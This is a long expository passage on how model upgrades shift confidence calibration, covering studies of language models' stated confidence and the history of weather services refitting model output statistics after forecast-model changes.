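Calibration changed between two successive Claude models, although accuracy stayed almost the same. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They calculated the true probability from United States life tables, so they could check each confidence score without waiting for an outcome. Accuracy was 54.5% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 54.0% for Sonnet 4, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.040 to 0.063 and mean confidence fell from 53.1% to 49.8%. The link between difficulty and overconfidence also became stronger, with the regression slope rising from 0.180 to 0.327. These are small changes on one unusual task,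 but comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed them.

System cards, the safety and testing reports that developers publish with new models, sometimes describe related changes. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but made slightly more false factual claims. It also found a surprising number of cases where Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. This resembles the invented example at the start of this section, but a deployer can't use such a description to set a threshold.

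Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which Kirgis and colleagues ran ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a name that the provider can reassign to updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second run. The test did not measure confidence, but an update under the same name could affect confidence scores as well.

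Most other evidence compares different models, which is only a stand-in for following one product across versions. Models from different vendors differ in size, training data, post-training and default settings at once. Successive versions of a product may share much of this, or the vendor may have rebuilt the product entirely. Differences between vendors therefore do not predict how far or in which direction one product's scores will move at the next release. In the previous section's experiment, even two models from one family differed by 38 points in when they escalated. Comparisons are more informative when they isolate something vendors often change between releases, such as post-training or the amount of reasoning.

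### Post-training, reasoning and size

A base model is a language model before post-training. In the GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI found that the base model's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy, and that post-training made this match worse. Later studies show that the effect depends on how one measures confidence.

Tao and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen3, both as base models and after post-training. They ran the post-trained models with and without reasoning before the answer. They took three confidence signals from each response: stated confidence, token probabilities, and a second model's rating of the hedging in the text. The averages over the six sizes are as follows.

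| | Base | Post-trained | Post-trained, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49% | 51% | 73% |
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ECE, token probabilities | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| ECE, hedging | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| AUROC, token probabilities | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| AUROC, hedging | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Tao and colleagues conclude that post-training improved calibration for all three signals. Their detailed results support this for stated confidence, but the ECE of token probabilities rose in all six sizes, in line with the GPT-4 finding. However, token probabilities became better at separating right answers from wrong ones in five of the six sizes. After post-training, they were therefore less accurate as probabilities but in most sizes more useful for choosing which cases to review, provided the deployer sets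 a new threshold.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, found the opposite for stated confidence. They tested 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on ten tasks, eight of which had a fixed set of possible answers, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions mean the same thing. On those eight tasks, the average ECE of stated confidence was 0.191 for base models and 0.287 for post-trained ones, a highly significant difference. (The study also compared stated with internal confidence, which a later section covers.)

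The two studies asked for confidence differently, which may explain part of their disagreement. Tao and colleagues gave every model the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues showed base models two worked examples, with confidence scores of either 5 and 6 or 4 and 5 out of 10, but gave post-trained models instructions in a system prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that the scores in such examples influence the scores models give, so the examples may have made the base models less overconfident. A weakness of Tao and colleagues' study is that they dropped responses that didn't follow the requested format, 17% on average, and weak models had more trouble with the format. Neither study justifies a general rule that post-training makes stated confidence better or worse.

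Zhang and colleagues also tested four version updates within model families. Only the update from Mistral 0.1 to 0.2 significantly changed the ECE of stated confidence, from 0.258 to 0.204. The ECE was almost the same for Qwen2.5 (0.144) and Qwen3 (0.151), but for the 14-billion-parameter base models, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 1.23 to 0.71 on the ten-point scale. When scores are this close together, a small change in the threshold can move many cases in or out of review, an effect the ECE does not measure.

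Turning on reasoning had a much larger effect than post-training in Tao and colleagues' tests. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy rose from 58.7% to 84.0% and the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.320 to 0.073. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 91% both with and without reasoning. Calibration would then have improved mainly because accuracy rose. This would be dangerous for a deployer if a vendor turned reasoning off to save money, because the scores might look much the same while the error rate rose from 16% to 41%.

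Larger models were generally better calibrated, but the gains in discrimination levelled off. Among the post-trained Qwen3 models without reasoning, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.663 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.320 at 8 billion and 0.228 at 32 billion. Across the same three sizes, AUROC rose from 0.526 to 0.712 and then fell to 0.689. Compressing a model's weights to save memory, which a hosting company might do without changing the model's name, made little difference. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the ECE of stated confidence rose from 0.266 to 0.269 with one method and 0.273 with another.

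A model can also be accurate and well calibrated but still bad at flagging its errors. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning got 91.5% of the questions right with an ECE of 0.075, but the AUROC of its stated confidence was only 0.578. This is close to the hypothetical Model A in the first section, whose scores were perfectly calibrated but useless for routing cases.

### When the task changes instead of the model

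A company that finds its new model overconfident may blame the upgrade when the real cause is a harder set of cases. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, which stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on logic questions from the law school admission test but mostly underconfident on science trivia and school reading questions. The researchers also used a life-expectancy task, in which they could vary the difficulty while keeping the question the same. When guessing the age at death to within a year, models stated 34.2% confidence, but the true probability of being right was 9.6%.

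People show the same pattern, and it may have a simple statistical cause. If confidence only loosely follows accuracy, it changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder or easier, which produces overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones.

Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, separated the effect of the model from that of the task by running four models on three catalogues. The models, each from a different vendor, were Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The catalogues were MovieLens films, Amazon toys and local businesses on Yelp. Each model was given a user's 30 most recent choices, recommended ten more items and stated its confidence. A recommendation counted as right if the item existed in the catalogue, whether or not the user would have liked it.

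| Catalogue | Recommendations that existed | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens films | 97.3% to 99.4% | All four models underconfident |
| Yelp businesses | 61.3% to 88.4% | Three underconfident, GPT-OSS overconfident |
| Amazon toys | 39.0% to 50.7% | All four models overconfident |

Mean confidence stayed between 67% and 86% in all twelve combinations of model and catalogue, so whether a model was overconfident or underconfident depended mainly on how many recommendations existed. Mistral and Claude were both underconfident on films and overconfident on toys, so a company that replaced Mistral with Claude would have seen errors in the same direction.

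Across the catalogues, Mistral's confidence averaged 84.8% and Claude's 72.9%. If recommendations scoring below 80% went to human review, switching from Mistral to Claude could have sent many more to reviewers, even though about half of the toys each model recommended did not exist.

The method used to check answers can also reverse the result. Ravikumar tested several methods of matching recommended titles to the catalogue against a person's labels. On the Amazon sample, the person found that 48.9% of the items existed. A widely used text-matching rule, run over the whole catalogue, gave 93.8%, because it accepted short catalogue entries as matches for longer titles. With that rule, the models would have looked underconfident on toys. The study instead used a language model, whose judgments agreed much more closely with the person's labels but were still wrong on about a fifth of the Amazon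 items, so the exact rates for toys are uncertain.

Ravikumar suggests that the models were rating how good their recommendations were, not whether the items existed. Explicitly asking about the catalogue moved the scores in opposite directions for different models. On Yelp, Llama's mean confidence rose from 75.4% to 85.6% and Claude's fell from 67.2% to 53.0%, although more of each model's recommendations existed than before.

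Ravikumar then tested whether a confidence threshold could filter out the invented items. Ravikumar used a separate group of users to set the thresholds, with the target of keeping between 80% and 95% of the real items. Across 48 combinations of model, catalogue and threshold, filtering lowered the share of invented items by a median of 0.02 percentage points and at most 1.65. The share rose in 18 of the 48. Recalibration could have lowered the models' stated confidence on toys to match the true rate, but a reviewer still could not have used the scores to tell which toys were real.

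## The 2001 upgrade of the United States global weather model

Weather services have used statistics to correct their models' output for about fifty years, and they upgrade the models every few years. They know within days whether a forecast was right, so they can measure how an upgrade affects corrections based on the old version. In 2001 the United States National Weather Service upgraded its global model, only a year after introducing a new set of corrections. Before the upgrade, it tested how the change would affect those corrections.

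### How model output statistics work

A weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how temperature, wind and moisture will change in each box. The boxes are many kilometres wide, so the model misses the hill or lake beside a particular weather station. Its approximations of clouds, snow and soil add further errors. Many of these errors recur, and model output statistics (MOS), which Glahn and Lowry described in 1972, makes use of that. Forecasters match several years of past model output with the weather that followed and fit a regression equation:

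$$\hat{T} = a + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

The predictors x are model outputs, such as the temperature 2 metres above the ground, and forecasters choose the constants a and b to minimise the squared error on the past cases. For the chance of rain, they code wet days as 1 and dry days as 0 and treat the equation's result as a probability. MOS is therefore a kind of recalibration that uses many inputs instead of a single confidence score.

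The constants depend on the model's usual errors. Suppose its afternoon temperatures at one station are always 4°F too low. The fitted equation adds 4°F, and the final forecasts are right on average. If an upgrade then makes the model's temperatures only 1°F too low, the old equation still adds 4°F, and the final forecasts become 3°F too warm. In general, if an upgrade changes each predictor by an average of $\delta_i$, the old equation changes the forecast by an average of $\sum b_i\delta_i$, whether or not the upgrade made the model more accurate.

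An upgrade that only reduces random errors does no such harm. Take a single predictor x = y + e, where y is the true temperature and e is a random error that averages zero and is unrelated to y. If a makes the forecasts right on average, the expected squared error is

$$(1-b)^2\sigma_y^2 + b^2\sigma_e^2$$

which falls whenever the random error $\sigma_e$ falls. If temperatures have a standard deviation of 10°F and the model's random error is 5°F, the best b is 0.8 and the final forecast has a typical error of 4.5°F. Cutting the random error to 3°F brings this down to 3.1°F with the old equation and 2.9°F with a new one. The main danger is a shift in the model's average error.

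### Three test months

*The New AVN/MRF MOS Development and Model Changes*, by Erickson, Dallavalle and Carroll, describes the 2001 upgrade from the viewpoint of the Meteorological Development Laboratory, the part of the service that produces the equations. The laboratory began using its new equations on May 30, 2000, and extended them over the following year. It fitted the medium-range equations, which forecast up to eight days ahead, to model runs from April 1997 to March 2000 and to a run for every fifth day from 1992 to 1996.

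The model had changed several times in those years. The laboratory left out five anomalous weeks from the summer of 1998 but judged that most of the other changes had little effect on the statistics. To make the equations less sensitive to future changes, it stored the model output on a standard grid, smoothed the predictors and added a predictor that does not depend on the model, how often certain kinds of weather occur at each station. It kept 2-metre temperature and dew point as predictors, although both are sensitive to model changes.

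In spring 2001 the National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), which run the service's models, planned to change how the model handled clouds and positioned hurricanes, partly to reduce false alarms of tropical storms. From March, NCEP supplied forecasts from the revised model, which ran in parallel with the one in service. The laboratory put the output of both versions into the same equations and checked the resulting forecasts of daily maximum and minimum temperature at about 330 sites. Because the weather was also the same for both, any difference between the forecasts came from the model.

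| Test period | Size of the temperature errors | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| March 2001 | Larger | About 2°F cooler than with the old version |
| February 2001, rerun later | Slightly smaller | From 1°F too warm to 0.5°F too cool |
| April 14 to May 15, 2001 | Somewhat larger | Cooler again |

The March forecasts of rain probability and cloud cover did not get worse. The laboratory reported the cooling to NCEP's modellers, who found an error in the code for snow albedo, the share of sunlight that snow reflects. If a model's snow reflects too much sunlight, the snow and the air above it stay too cold. The modellers fixed the error on April 14, but it was only part of the cause, since the two later tests still showed a cool shift.

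In the February test, the new version's errors were slightly smaller overall, so an accuracy check alone would have favoured it, even though the average error had changed sign. The national figures also hid a larger problem in Alaska, where forecasts became 1.5°F too cool and accuracy fell for lead times beyond five days.

The upgrade went into use on May 16, 2001, with the cool bias still present. Other tests had shown better forecasts of tropical circulation and no more false tropical-storm alarms, and the service decided this outweighed the bias. That seems reasonable, because a regression can later remove a steady error of a degree or two, but it is much harder to correct for a storm that exists only in the model.

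### Older data or newer data

The laboratory then tested whether using data from several old model versions had made the equations worse. The warm-season temperature equations in use were based on data from 1992 to 1999. The laboratory fitted one alternative set to data from 1997 to 2000 and another to data from only 1999 and 2000, when the model's physics had been most uniform. It applied all three sets to the new model's output for April 14 to May 15, 2001.

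The equations from 1999–2000 had the largest errors. Those from 1997–2000 did significantly better, and the equations in service were slightly better still. None of them did as well on the new model as the equations in service did on the old one.

Erickson and colleagues concluded that a long record with varied weather and several model versions gives the most robust equations. But the shortest record had both fewer cases and fewer versions, so the test cannot show which mattered more. The test also covered only a month, and none of the three records included the new version. The result therefore shows only that the most recent data from earlier versions were a poor substitute for data from the model in use, not that old data are better. Services can also blend old and new data or rerun the new model on past dates, which the next section covers.

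### A one-day correction

The traditional remedy was to collect one or two seasons of forecasts from the new model and refit the equations, but the model could have changed again by then. The laboratory tested a stopgap that estimated the model's error from a single day:

$$T_{\text{corrected}} = T_{\text{forecast}} - (T_{\text{previous}} - T_{\text{now}})$$

Here $T_{\text{previous}}$ is yesterday's forecast for the present moment, and $T_{\text{now}}$ is the current analysis, the estimate of present conditions from which the next model run starts. Suppose yesterday's forecast was 50°F and the analysis is 53°F. The forecast was 3°F too low, so the formula adds 3°F to today's forecasts. A three-day forecast of 58°F becomes 61°F.

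This works only if the model's systematic error appears within a day, stays about the same at longer lead times and is larger than its random error. The parallel runs supported the first condition, because the old and new versions started from almost identical temperatures but the new one was consistently cooler after 24 hours.

The laboratory applied the formula to the model's temperatures at four levels, from near the ground to about 3 kilometres up, rather than to the final forecasts. It then fitted new equations to the corrected data from 1997 to 2000. The correction removed from each old forecast the estimated error of the model version that made it, so data from several versions could be used for the new one. For comparison, the laboratory also fitted control equations to uncorrected data from the same years.

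From mid-April to mid-May, the corrected equations predicted maximum temperatures on the new model more accurately than either the control equations or the equations in service. At most lead times, they were nearly as accurate as the equations in service had been on the old model. They also cut the cold bias by about 1.5°F at all but the shortest lead time, although the method became less useful at longer lead times. The corrected forecasts remained accurate and relatively unbiased from May 16 to August 31.

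The correction reduced the bias but lost some information about the weather. One day's error is partly chance, so subtracting it adds noise, and the corrected temperatures correlated less closely with the observed maximum and minimum than the uncorrected ones did. The laboratory therefore had to force the corrected temperatures into the equations and exclude the uncorrected ones. It also had to leave out the 2-metre temperature, one of the best predictors, because the stored parallel runs lacked its starting values.

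A longer record makes the bias estimate less noisy. If random errors have a standard deviation of 3°F, an estimate from one day is typically off by 3°F, while an average over 30 independent days is off by about 0.5°F. Errors on neighbouring days tend to be similar, so the real gain would be smaller.

Erickson and colleagues did not report that the service had adopted the one-day correction. When they wrote, the laboratory was testing a regression that corrected the final temperature forecasts instead. The regression used the last 30 days of forecasts and observations for each station and lead time, with monthly updates. Erickson and colleagues were also considering combining MOS forecasts from several models.

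They expected the 30-day method to suit temperature and wind but to be difficult to use for rain probability or cloud height, because the relevant events are rare. Something that happens on one day in twenty occurs only once or twice in 30 days. A company rechecking a confidence threshold has the same problem. If 99% of the decisions above the threshold are right, a sample of 300 contains only about three errors.

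### Later upgrades

In 2012, NCEP's modellers learned that the global model, by then called the Global Forecast System (GFS), had been too cold and too moist for months. Caruso Magee, who led production control at NCEP, announced that the last major upgrade had introduced wrong tables for the land surface. Correcting them removed the warm-season errors and improved the MOS forecasts of temperature and dew point. The correction made no significant difference to hurricane tracks or to the pressure patterns about 5 kilometres up, a standard measure of skill, so a check limited to those measures would have missed the error.

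Before the 2017 upgrade, NCEP asked regional offices and specialist centres for their recommendations. *Implementation Plans for FV3 based GFS and GEFS in NEMS* (Tallapragada, 2017) lists twelve in favour. One came from the MOS laboratory, which saw little sign of a dramatic effect on its forecasts. The National Hurricane Center opposed the upgrade because Atlantic track forecasts two to three days ahead had become 9–10% less skilful, but NCEP's director approved it. Snow albedo was again among the problems, and this time the upgrade was meant to fix it.

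Tests of the model itself became much longer. For the 2019 upgrade, which replaced the core code that calculates air motion, NCEP (2019) ran the new version on past dates from May 2015 to May 2018 and in real time from April 1, 2018.

New MOS equations did not accompany every model upgrade. NCEP had announced new equations in direct response to one earlier upgrade, but its list of changes shows new GFS equations in October 2018, the new core in June 2019, another major version in March 2021 and the next new equations only in June 2023. The National Weather Service's *Changes to the GFS-based Model Output Statistics (MOS) Guidance* (2023) explains that the laboratory fitted the new temperature, dew-point and wind equations only to data from the new core. For four years, equations based at least partly on the old core had corrected the output of the new one. The service gave no figures for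 the effect on accuracy, but it promised users at least 30 days of parallel data before the 2023 change.

When a weather model is retired, its MOS equations become useless, and so may other products that depend on them. The National Weather Service's *Proposed Termination NAM MOS* (2025) describes aviation forecasts of lightning, thunderstorms and rain that used MOS forecasts from a regional model, the North American Mesoscale model (NAM), as inputs. The service planned to feed them GFS MOS forecasts instead, so until it could recalibrate them, a correction designed for NAM MOS would run on GFS MOS.

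The National Weather Service planned to stop the old regional models on the day their replacement started, according to its *Termination of the NAM, SREF, HREF, HiresW, and NAM MOS* (2026). NOAA, its parent agency, gives the launch date as November 3, 2026. The service's *Implementation of the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS)* (2026) had scheduled parallel data from August 11, which would have given users twelve weeks to adapt.

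The service also recommended its National Blend of Models, which combines and corrects the output of many models, as a substitute for NAM MOS. Version 5.0 went live in May 2026, again after a period of parallel data. According to the National Weather Service's *Upgrade of National Blend of Models Guidance effective April 23, 2026* (2026), the new version corrects temperature, humidity and some other quantities with quantile mapping instead of a running average of recent errors. Quantile mapping replaces a forecast value with the observed value of the same rank, so a forecast at the model's 90th percentile becomes the 90th percentile of past observations. This corrects the values but keeps the forecasts in the same order. Version 5.0 also uses the output of two AI weather models, one of them the service's own.

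Some changes come without such preparation. The National Weather Service issued *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026) on July 27, 2026, more than seven hours after the nominal start of the first run with the upgraded AI model, which is one of the blend's new inputs. In June, the National Weather Service's *Upgrade of the Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS) to Version 12.3.20* (2026) announced a bug fix to another model on the day the fix took effect.

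In April 2026 the National Weather Service proposed a much larger change, version 17 of the GFS, for that October. Its *Proposed Upgrade to the Global Forecast System* (2026) includes a new land-surface model and a new way of using snow observations. In earlier tests, described in *Overview of GFSv17* (2025), Thomas, Meixner and Sun found that updating the snow albedo brought the new version's 2-metre temperatures closer to those of the version then in use. The proposal does not mention new MOS equations, although errors in the treatment of snow and land had affected MOS temperature forecasts in 2001 and 2012.

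## How weather services refit their corrections after an upgrade

Canada's weather service refitted its statistical corrections about once a week for 25 years, so it did not have to wait years after an upgrade for new equations. Its system, Updateable Model Output Statistics (UMOS), used regression to correct a weather model's output for individual stations, as ordinary model output statistics (MOS) does, but it could start fitting its equations to a new model version after about a month of forecasts.

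### Canada's weekly refits

Canada had already given up on ordinary MOS once. Wilson and Casati (2020), in *Statistical Postprocessing of Operational NWP Output*, recount that the weather service introduced its first MOS forecasts in 1986 and had replaced them all by 1989. Its models changed often, and adding a second model had doubled the work of fitting equations and storing data. The service went back to an older method called perfect prog, which fits equations relating the observed state of the atmosphere to the weather at a station, then applies them to a model's forecast as if the forecast were perfect. These equations work with any model but do not correct the model's own errors.

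For wind, researchers adjusted the perfect prog equations to the model then in use. These equations stayed in use from 1989 to 2000, although the model changed several times. Wilson and Casati think forecast quality must have fallen, but no forecaster complained. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that an old correction still works.

UMOS made frequent refits cheap by storing running totals instead of individual cases. With a single predictor x and an outcome y, the regression constants are

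$$b = \frac{n\sum xy - \sum x \sum y}{n\sum x^2 - \left(\sum x\right)^2} \qquad a = \frac{\sum y - b\sum x}{n}$$

The service needs only the number of cases n and four sums to calculate them, and each new day adds one term to each sum. With many predictors, the sums form a matrix of squares and cross-products. The service kept separate matrices for each station, season and lead time, updated them daily, and started a new set whenever the model changed. To combine two versions, it multiplied each version's matrix S by a weight and added the results:

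$$S = w_{\text{new}}\,S_{\text{new}} + w_{\text{old}}\,S_{\text{old}}$$

This has the same effect as giving every case from a version the same weight.

UMOS used no cases from a new version until there were 30 for temperature and wind, or 35 for rain. It used only cases from the new version once there were 300 for temperature, 325 for wind or 350 for rain. The upper limit was highest for rain because tests had shown that the rain equations took longer to settle. Between the lower and upper limits, each new case counted as up to 1.6 cases, and the old cases were weighted to bring the total to the equivalent of 300.

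Suppose a station has 600 cases from the old version and 100 from the new one. At the maximum weight, the new cases count as 160 and the old ones as 140, or 0.23 each. The new cases then make up 53% of the total weight, although they are only 14% of the cases. Without any extra weight, their share would be 33%. The 53% is an upper limit for this sample size, since the extra weight has to shrink as new cases accumulate.

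A blend reduces the error that an upgrade causes but does not remove it. In the previous section's example, the upgrade shrank a model's cold error from 4°F to 1°F, so the old correction left the forecasts 3°F too warm. If the correction adds the average past error, the 53% blend adds 0.53 × 1 + 0.47 × 4 = 2.4°F, which leaves the forecasts 1.4°F too warm. The remaining error shrinks as new cases come in.

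### The switch of September 2001

On September 11, 2001, the service upgraded its regional model. The main change was a new treatment of the land surface, which directly affects temperatures near the ground. The new version had run alongside the old one for about six weeks, so UMOS had about 35 cases from it on the first day, along with several hundred from the old version. Under the weighting rule, those 35 cases could supply at most 19% of the evidence for temperature.

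The service compared the first three weeks of UMOS forecasts at 222 stations with the new model's raw output and with perfect prog forecasts from the same model. The raw and perfect prog temperatures were too cold, especially in the afternoon, while the UMOS temperatures were slightly too warm. This overcorrection is to be expected from equations still based mainly on the old version's larger errors. With the average error set aside, UMOS explained 2–3% more of the variation in temperature than perfect prog did.

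For wind speed 18 hours ahead, UMOS predicted the right category 53% of the time, compared with 36% for perfect prog and 39% for the raw output. Part of this gap may be because UMOS predicted the highest speed over three hours, while the other two predicted the speed at one moment. For rain, UMOS was slightly better for the first 18 hours, and after that there was little difference.

UMOS's wind forecasts were more accurate than before, but they predicted winds in the lightest category too often. As a result, the program that wrote the public forecasts mentioned wind too often. The service concluded that it would have to adjust how it interpreted the wind forecasts.

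These comparisons do not show how much the new cases helped, because UMOS and perfect prog are different methods. Vallée and Wilson, in *Updateable Model Output Statistics*, tested this directly by running two sets of equations on the new model from January 3 to April 2, 2002. One set used only data from before the upgrade, and the other added the new version's winter data, which covered about two months at the start of the test and nearly five at the end.

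The old equations overcorrected the model's cold bias, and the blended ones still overcorrected it, but by less. The blended equations also predicted the correct one of four cloud cover categories more often at all 16 lead times, but by only 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points. Nine hours ahead, for example, they were right 43.8% of the time, compared with 41.0% for the old equations. For this upgrade, weekly refitting therefore worked modestly better than leaving the old equations in place.

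### Limits of the blend, and a successor

Austria copied the Canadian design for forecasts at 1,045 sites. *Development of updateable model output statistics (UMOS) system for air temperature* describes how South Korea adapted it for two quite different models. According to Stauffer's presentation *The Austrian updateable model output statistic system (A-UMOS)*, collecting 300 cases takes two years because summer and winter have separate equations. A service that introduces a new model version every year therefore cannot complete the transition.

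Stauffer also found that forecasts of common events improved, but the system gradually lost what it had learned about rare ones. As the old cases lose weight, so do the few rare events among them, and the new record may not contain any to replace them.

Maintaining the corrections was also a burden. In 2018 the Canadian service replaced the UMOS forecasts of rain probability and cloud with smoothed model output, which took less work to manage but no longer corrected the model's bias. In 2013, the UMOS cloud forecasts had been right about 15% more often than the raw model output. Wilson and Casati describe a worrying trend of treating model output as good enough.

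In July 2025 the Meteorological Service of Canada (2025) introduced PROGNOS, a successor to UMOS that covers three times as many Canadian stations and adapts more easily to model changes. The service described PROGNOS forecasts as better than or comparable to those from UMOS. Both sets of forecasts were available until October 22, the date set for withdrawing the UMOS data (Meteorological Service of Canada, 2025). Teakles (2017) presented a prototype that could weight past cases by age, season, or whether they came before or after a change in the model's design. The service may publish no corrected forecast for a station whose observations are too few or too poor to fit a correction, according to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Global Deterministic Prediction System (GDPS) data statistically post-processed in GeoJSON format*.

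### Running the new model on past dates

A service can avoid the shortage of new cases by running the new version on past dates. Meteorologists call the results reforecasts. The outcomes are already known, so the service can fit new equations before the upgrade, using several years of forecasts from a single model version. A long record is also more likely to contain rare events.

The main obstacle is the computing power that reforecasts require. *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing* (Demaeyer and Vannitsem, 2019) reports that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the United States National Weather Service each produce hundreds of reforecasts a week. *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts* (Primo, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) points out that the same computing power could be used for a finer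 grid or more forecasts per run.

A small set of reforecasts may be enough to start with. In July 2009, Canadian forecasters moved an air-quality version of UMOS to a model with different chemistry and emissions data, using about 100 cases made by running the new model on past dates. *UMOS-AQ* (Antonopoulos, Bourgouin and colleagues, 2009) reports no noticeable effect on forecast quality. However, its results for the old and new models come from different years, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

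Demaeyer and Vannitsem propose calculating the effect of a small upgrade instead of running the new model on past dates. They use a correction of the form α + βy, where y is the model's forecast and x is the observed value:

$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_x}{\sigma_y} \qquad \alpha = \bar{x} - \beta\,\bar{y}$$

The correction uses only the mean and standard deviation of the new model's forecasts from that model. Demaeyer and Vannitsem estimate both with response theory, which calculates how a small change in a system's equations alters its average behaviour. They start from the old model's runs and add the estimated effect of the change. In a simplified model of the atmosphere, this worked for forecasts up to four days ahead, beyond which the correction was no longer useful anyway. They did not test it on a full weather model. The method also requires access to the model's equations and a change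 small enough for the approximation to hold.

### Short windows and long archives

Services without reforecasts must decide how much of their old record to keep. A sliding window uses only the most recent weeks, so within a month or two all of its data come from the new version. A long archive includes data from several versions but gives steadier estimates. In *Remember the past*, Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020) compared the two approaches before and after an ECMWF upgrade.

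They corrected temperature forecasts for 12 to 72 hours ahead at 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. The forecasts came from an ensemble, a set of model runs with slightly different starting conditions, whose spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is. The correction turns the ensemble's mean m and standard deviation s into a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

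$$\mu = \beta_0 + \beta_1 m \qquad \log\sigma = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 s$$

The correction therefore adjusts the forecast's uncertainty as well as its temperature. The sliding-window method estimated the four coefficients from the last 40 days. One alternative added the 81 days around the same date in earlier years, for a total of more than 300 days. Another used four years of data and let the coefficients vary smoothly with the season.

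Lang and colleagues scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score from a single yes-or-no event to a whole distribution. The two methods that used several years of data beat the 40-day window by a median of about 3–5%. The researchers then looked at the upgrade of March 8, 2016, when ECMWF made the model's grid finer. They chose it because a finer grid changes the height of the model's terrain, which changes the temperature errors.

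| Position of the upgrade | Long records compared with the 40-day window: plains and foothills | Alpine stations |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the training and test periods | Better | Better, with the largest gains |
| Between the training and test periods | Better | No better |
| Within the training period | Better | Better |

At the alpine stations, the long record stopped being an advantage only when testing began immediately after the upgrade. One long-record method was never refitted during that two-year test, but it still beat the daily-updated window in the plains and foothills.

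The reason is a trade-off between bias and variance. A short window has little bias after an upgrade, but its few cases make the estimates noisy. At Innsbruck, the coefficients from the 40-day window fluctuated and differed greatly from one year to the next. A long record reduces this noise but may include errors that the new version no longer makes.

A simplified case shows when the trade pays. Suppose a correction only has to estimate the model's average error, from N cases with the new version and M with the old one. Let σ now be the standard deviation of the random error in a single case and Δ the shift in the average error at the upgrade. The expected squared error of the estimate is

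$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N} \;\text{ with new cases only} \qquad \left(\frac{M\Delta}{N+M}\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N+M} \;\text{ with all cases}$$

The second expression is smaller when

$$|\Delta| < \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{M}}$$

The right-hand side is the difference that chance would typically produce between the two versions' estimated errors. Old cases are therefore worth keeping when the shift is smaller than this limit. With a random error of 3°F, 40 new cases and 300 old ones, the limit is 0.5°F. If errors on neighbouring days are so similar that four days are only as informative as one independent case, the limit rises to 1°F.

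The cold shift of about 2°F that the United States found in its March 2001 test would exceed both limits. The calculation also supports phasing out old data gradually, as Canada did, because the limit falls as new cases accumulate, reaching about 0.2°F with 300 independent cases from each version. Real corrections have several coefficients to estimate, which usually makes a short window noisier than in this example.

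Lang and colleagues tested one variable and one upgrade, and they warn that the result may differ for other variables and upgrades. They note that a short window may be good enough for a service with less than a year of data.

### German wind gusts

The German weather service made three major changes to its regional ensemble. In March 2017 it changed how the model uses observations to set its starting conditions, in May 2018 it made the grid finer and enlarged the forecast area, and in February 2021 it replaced the model. Primo and colleagues used this record to test corrections for the probability of strong wind gusts at 170 stations.

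Researchers compared neural networks trained on a long record that spanned model changes with networks trained only on data from after a major change. For forecasts from July 2022 to June 2023, one network learned from about 83,000 cases from the new model and another from about 324,000 cases going back to March 2017. The longer record generally gave slightly better results, both in this test and in a similar one for 2020, but it raised the total computing time from about 6 hours to 24.

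The networks received the model version as an input, in the form of a yes-or-no indicator for each major change. In a linear regression, such an indicator v would work like this:

$$\hat{y} = a + bx + cv$$

Here the indicator v is 0 before the upgrade and 1 after it. Fitting the equation to the whole record estimates the relation between x and y, while c corrects for a shift in the average error. A neural network can also learn that other relations changed with the version. The indicator does not help on the first day of a new version, because there are no outcomes yet for estimating its effect. The service's own regression system, ModelMIX, also used an indicator and gave cases from the new model double weight.

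More data did not help every method. A simple correction like the one Lang and colleagues studied worked better when fitted to data from after the latest upgrade than to a longer record with version indicators. This does not contradict their result, because the post-upgrade record had 585 cases per station instead of 40. That many new cases leave little noise for the older data to remove.

Adding recent wind observations as inputs mattered more than the length of the record, at least for the first few hours. Forecasts improved mainly because they became better at distinguishing windy hours from calm ones, which recalibrating a single score could not have achieved.

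Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential model confidence sets*, examined what happened to corrections that nobody refitted. They took eight methods trained on forecasts from 2010 to 2015 and followed them from 2016 to 2023, through all three upgrades. The forecasts covered gusts 18 hours ahead at 166 stations. At each date, they calculated the set of methods that could still be the best. Their procedure keeps the best methods in that set at every date with at least 90% confidence, however often users check the results.

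In the average over all stations, two neural networks stayed in the set for the whole period. The raw ensemble dropped out first, followed by the other corrections. The set was less stable at individual stations. After the 2021 upgrade, a third neural network returned at a growing number of stations, while one of the first two dropped out at some stations in the final year.

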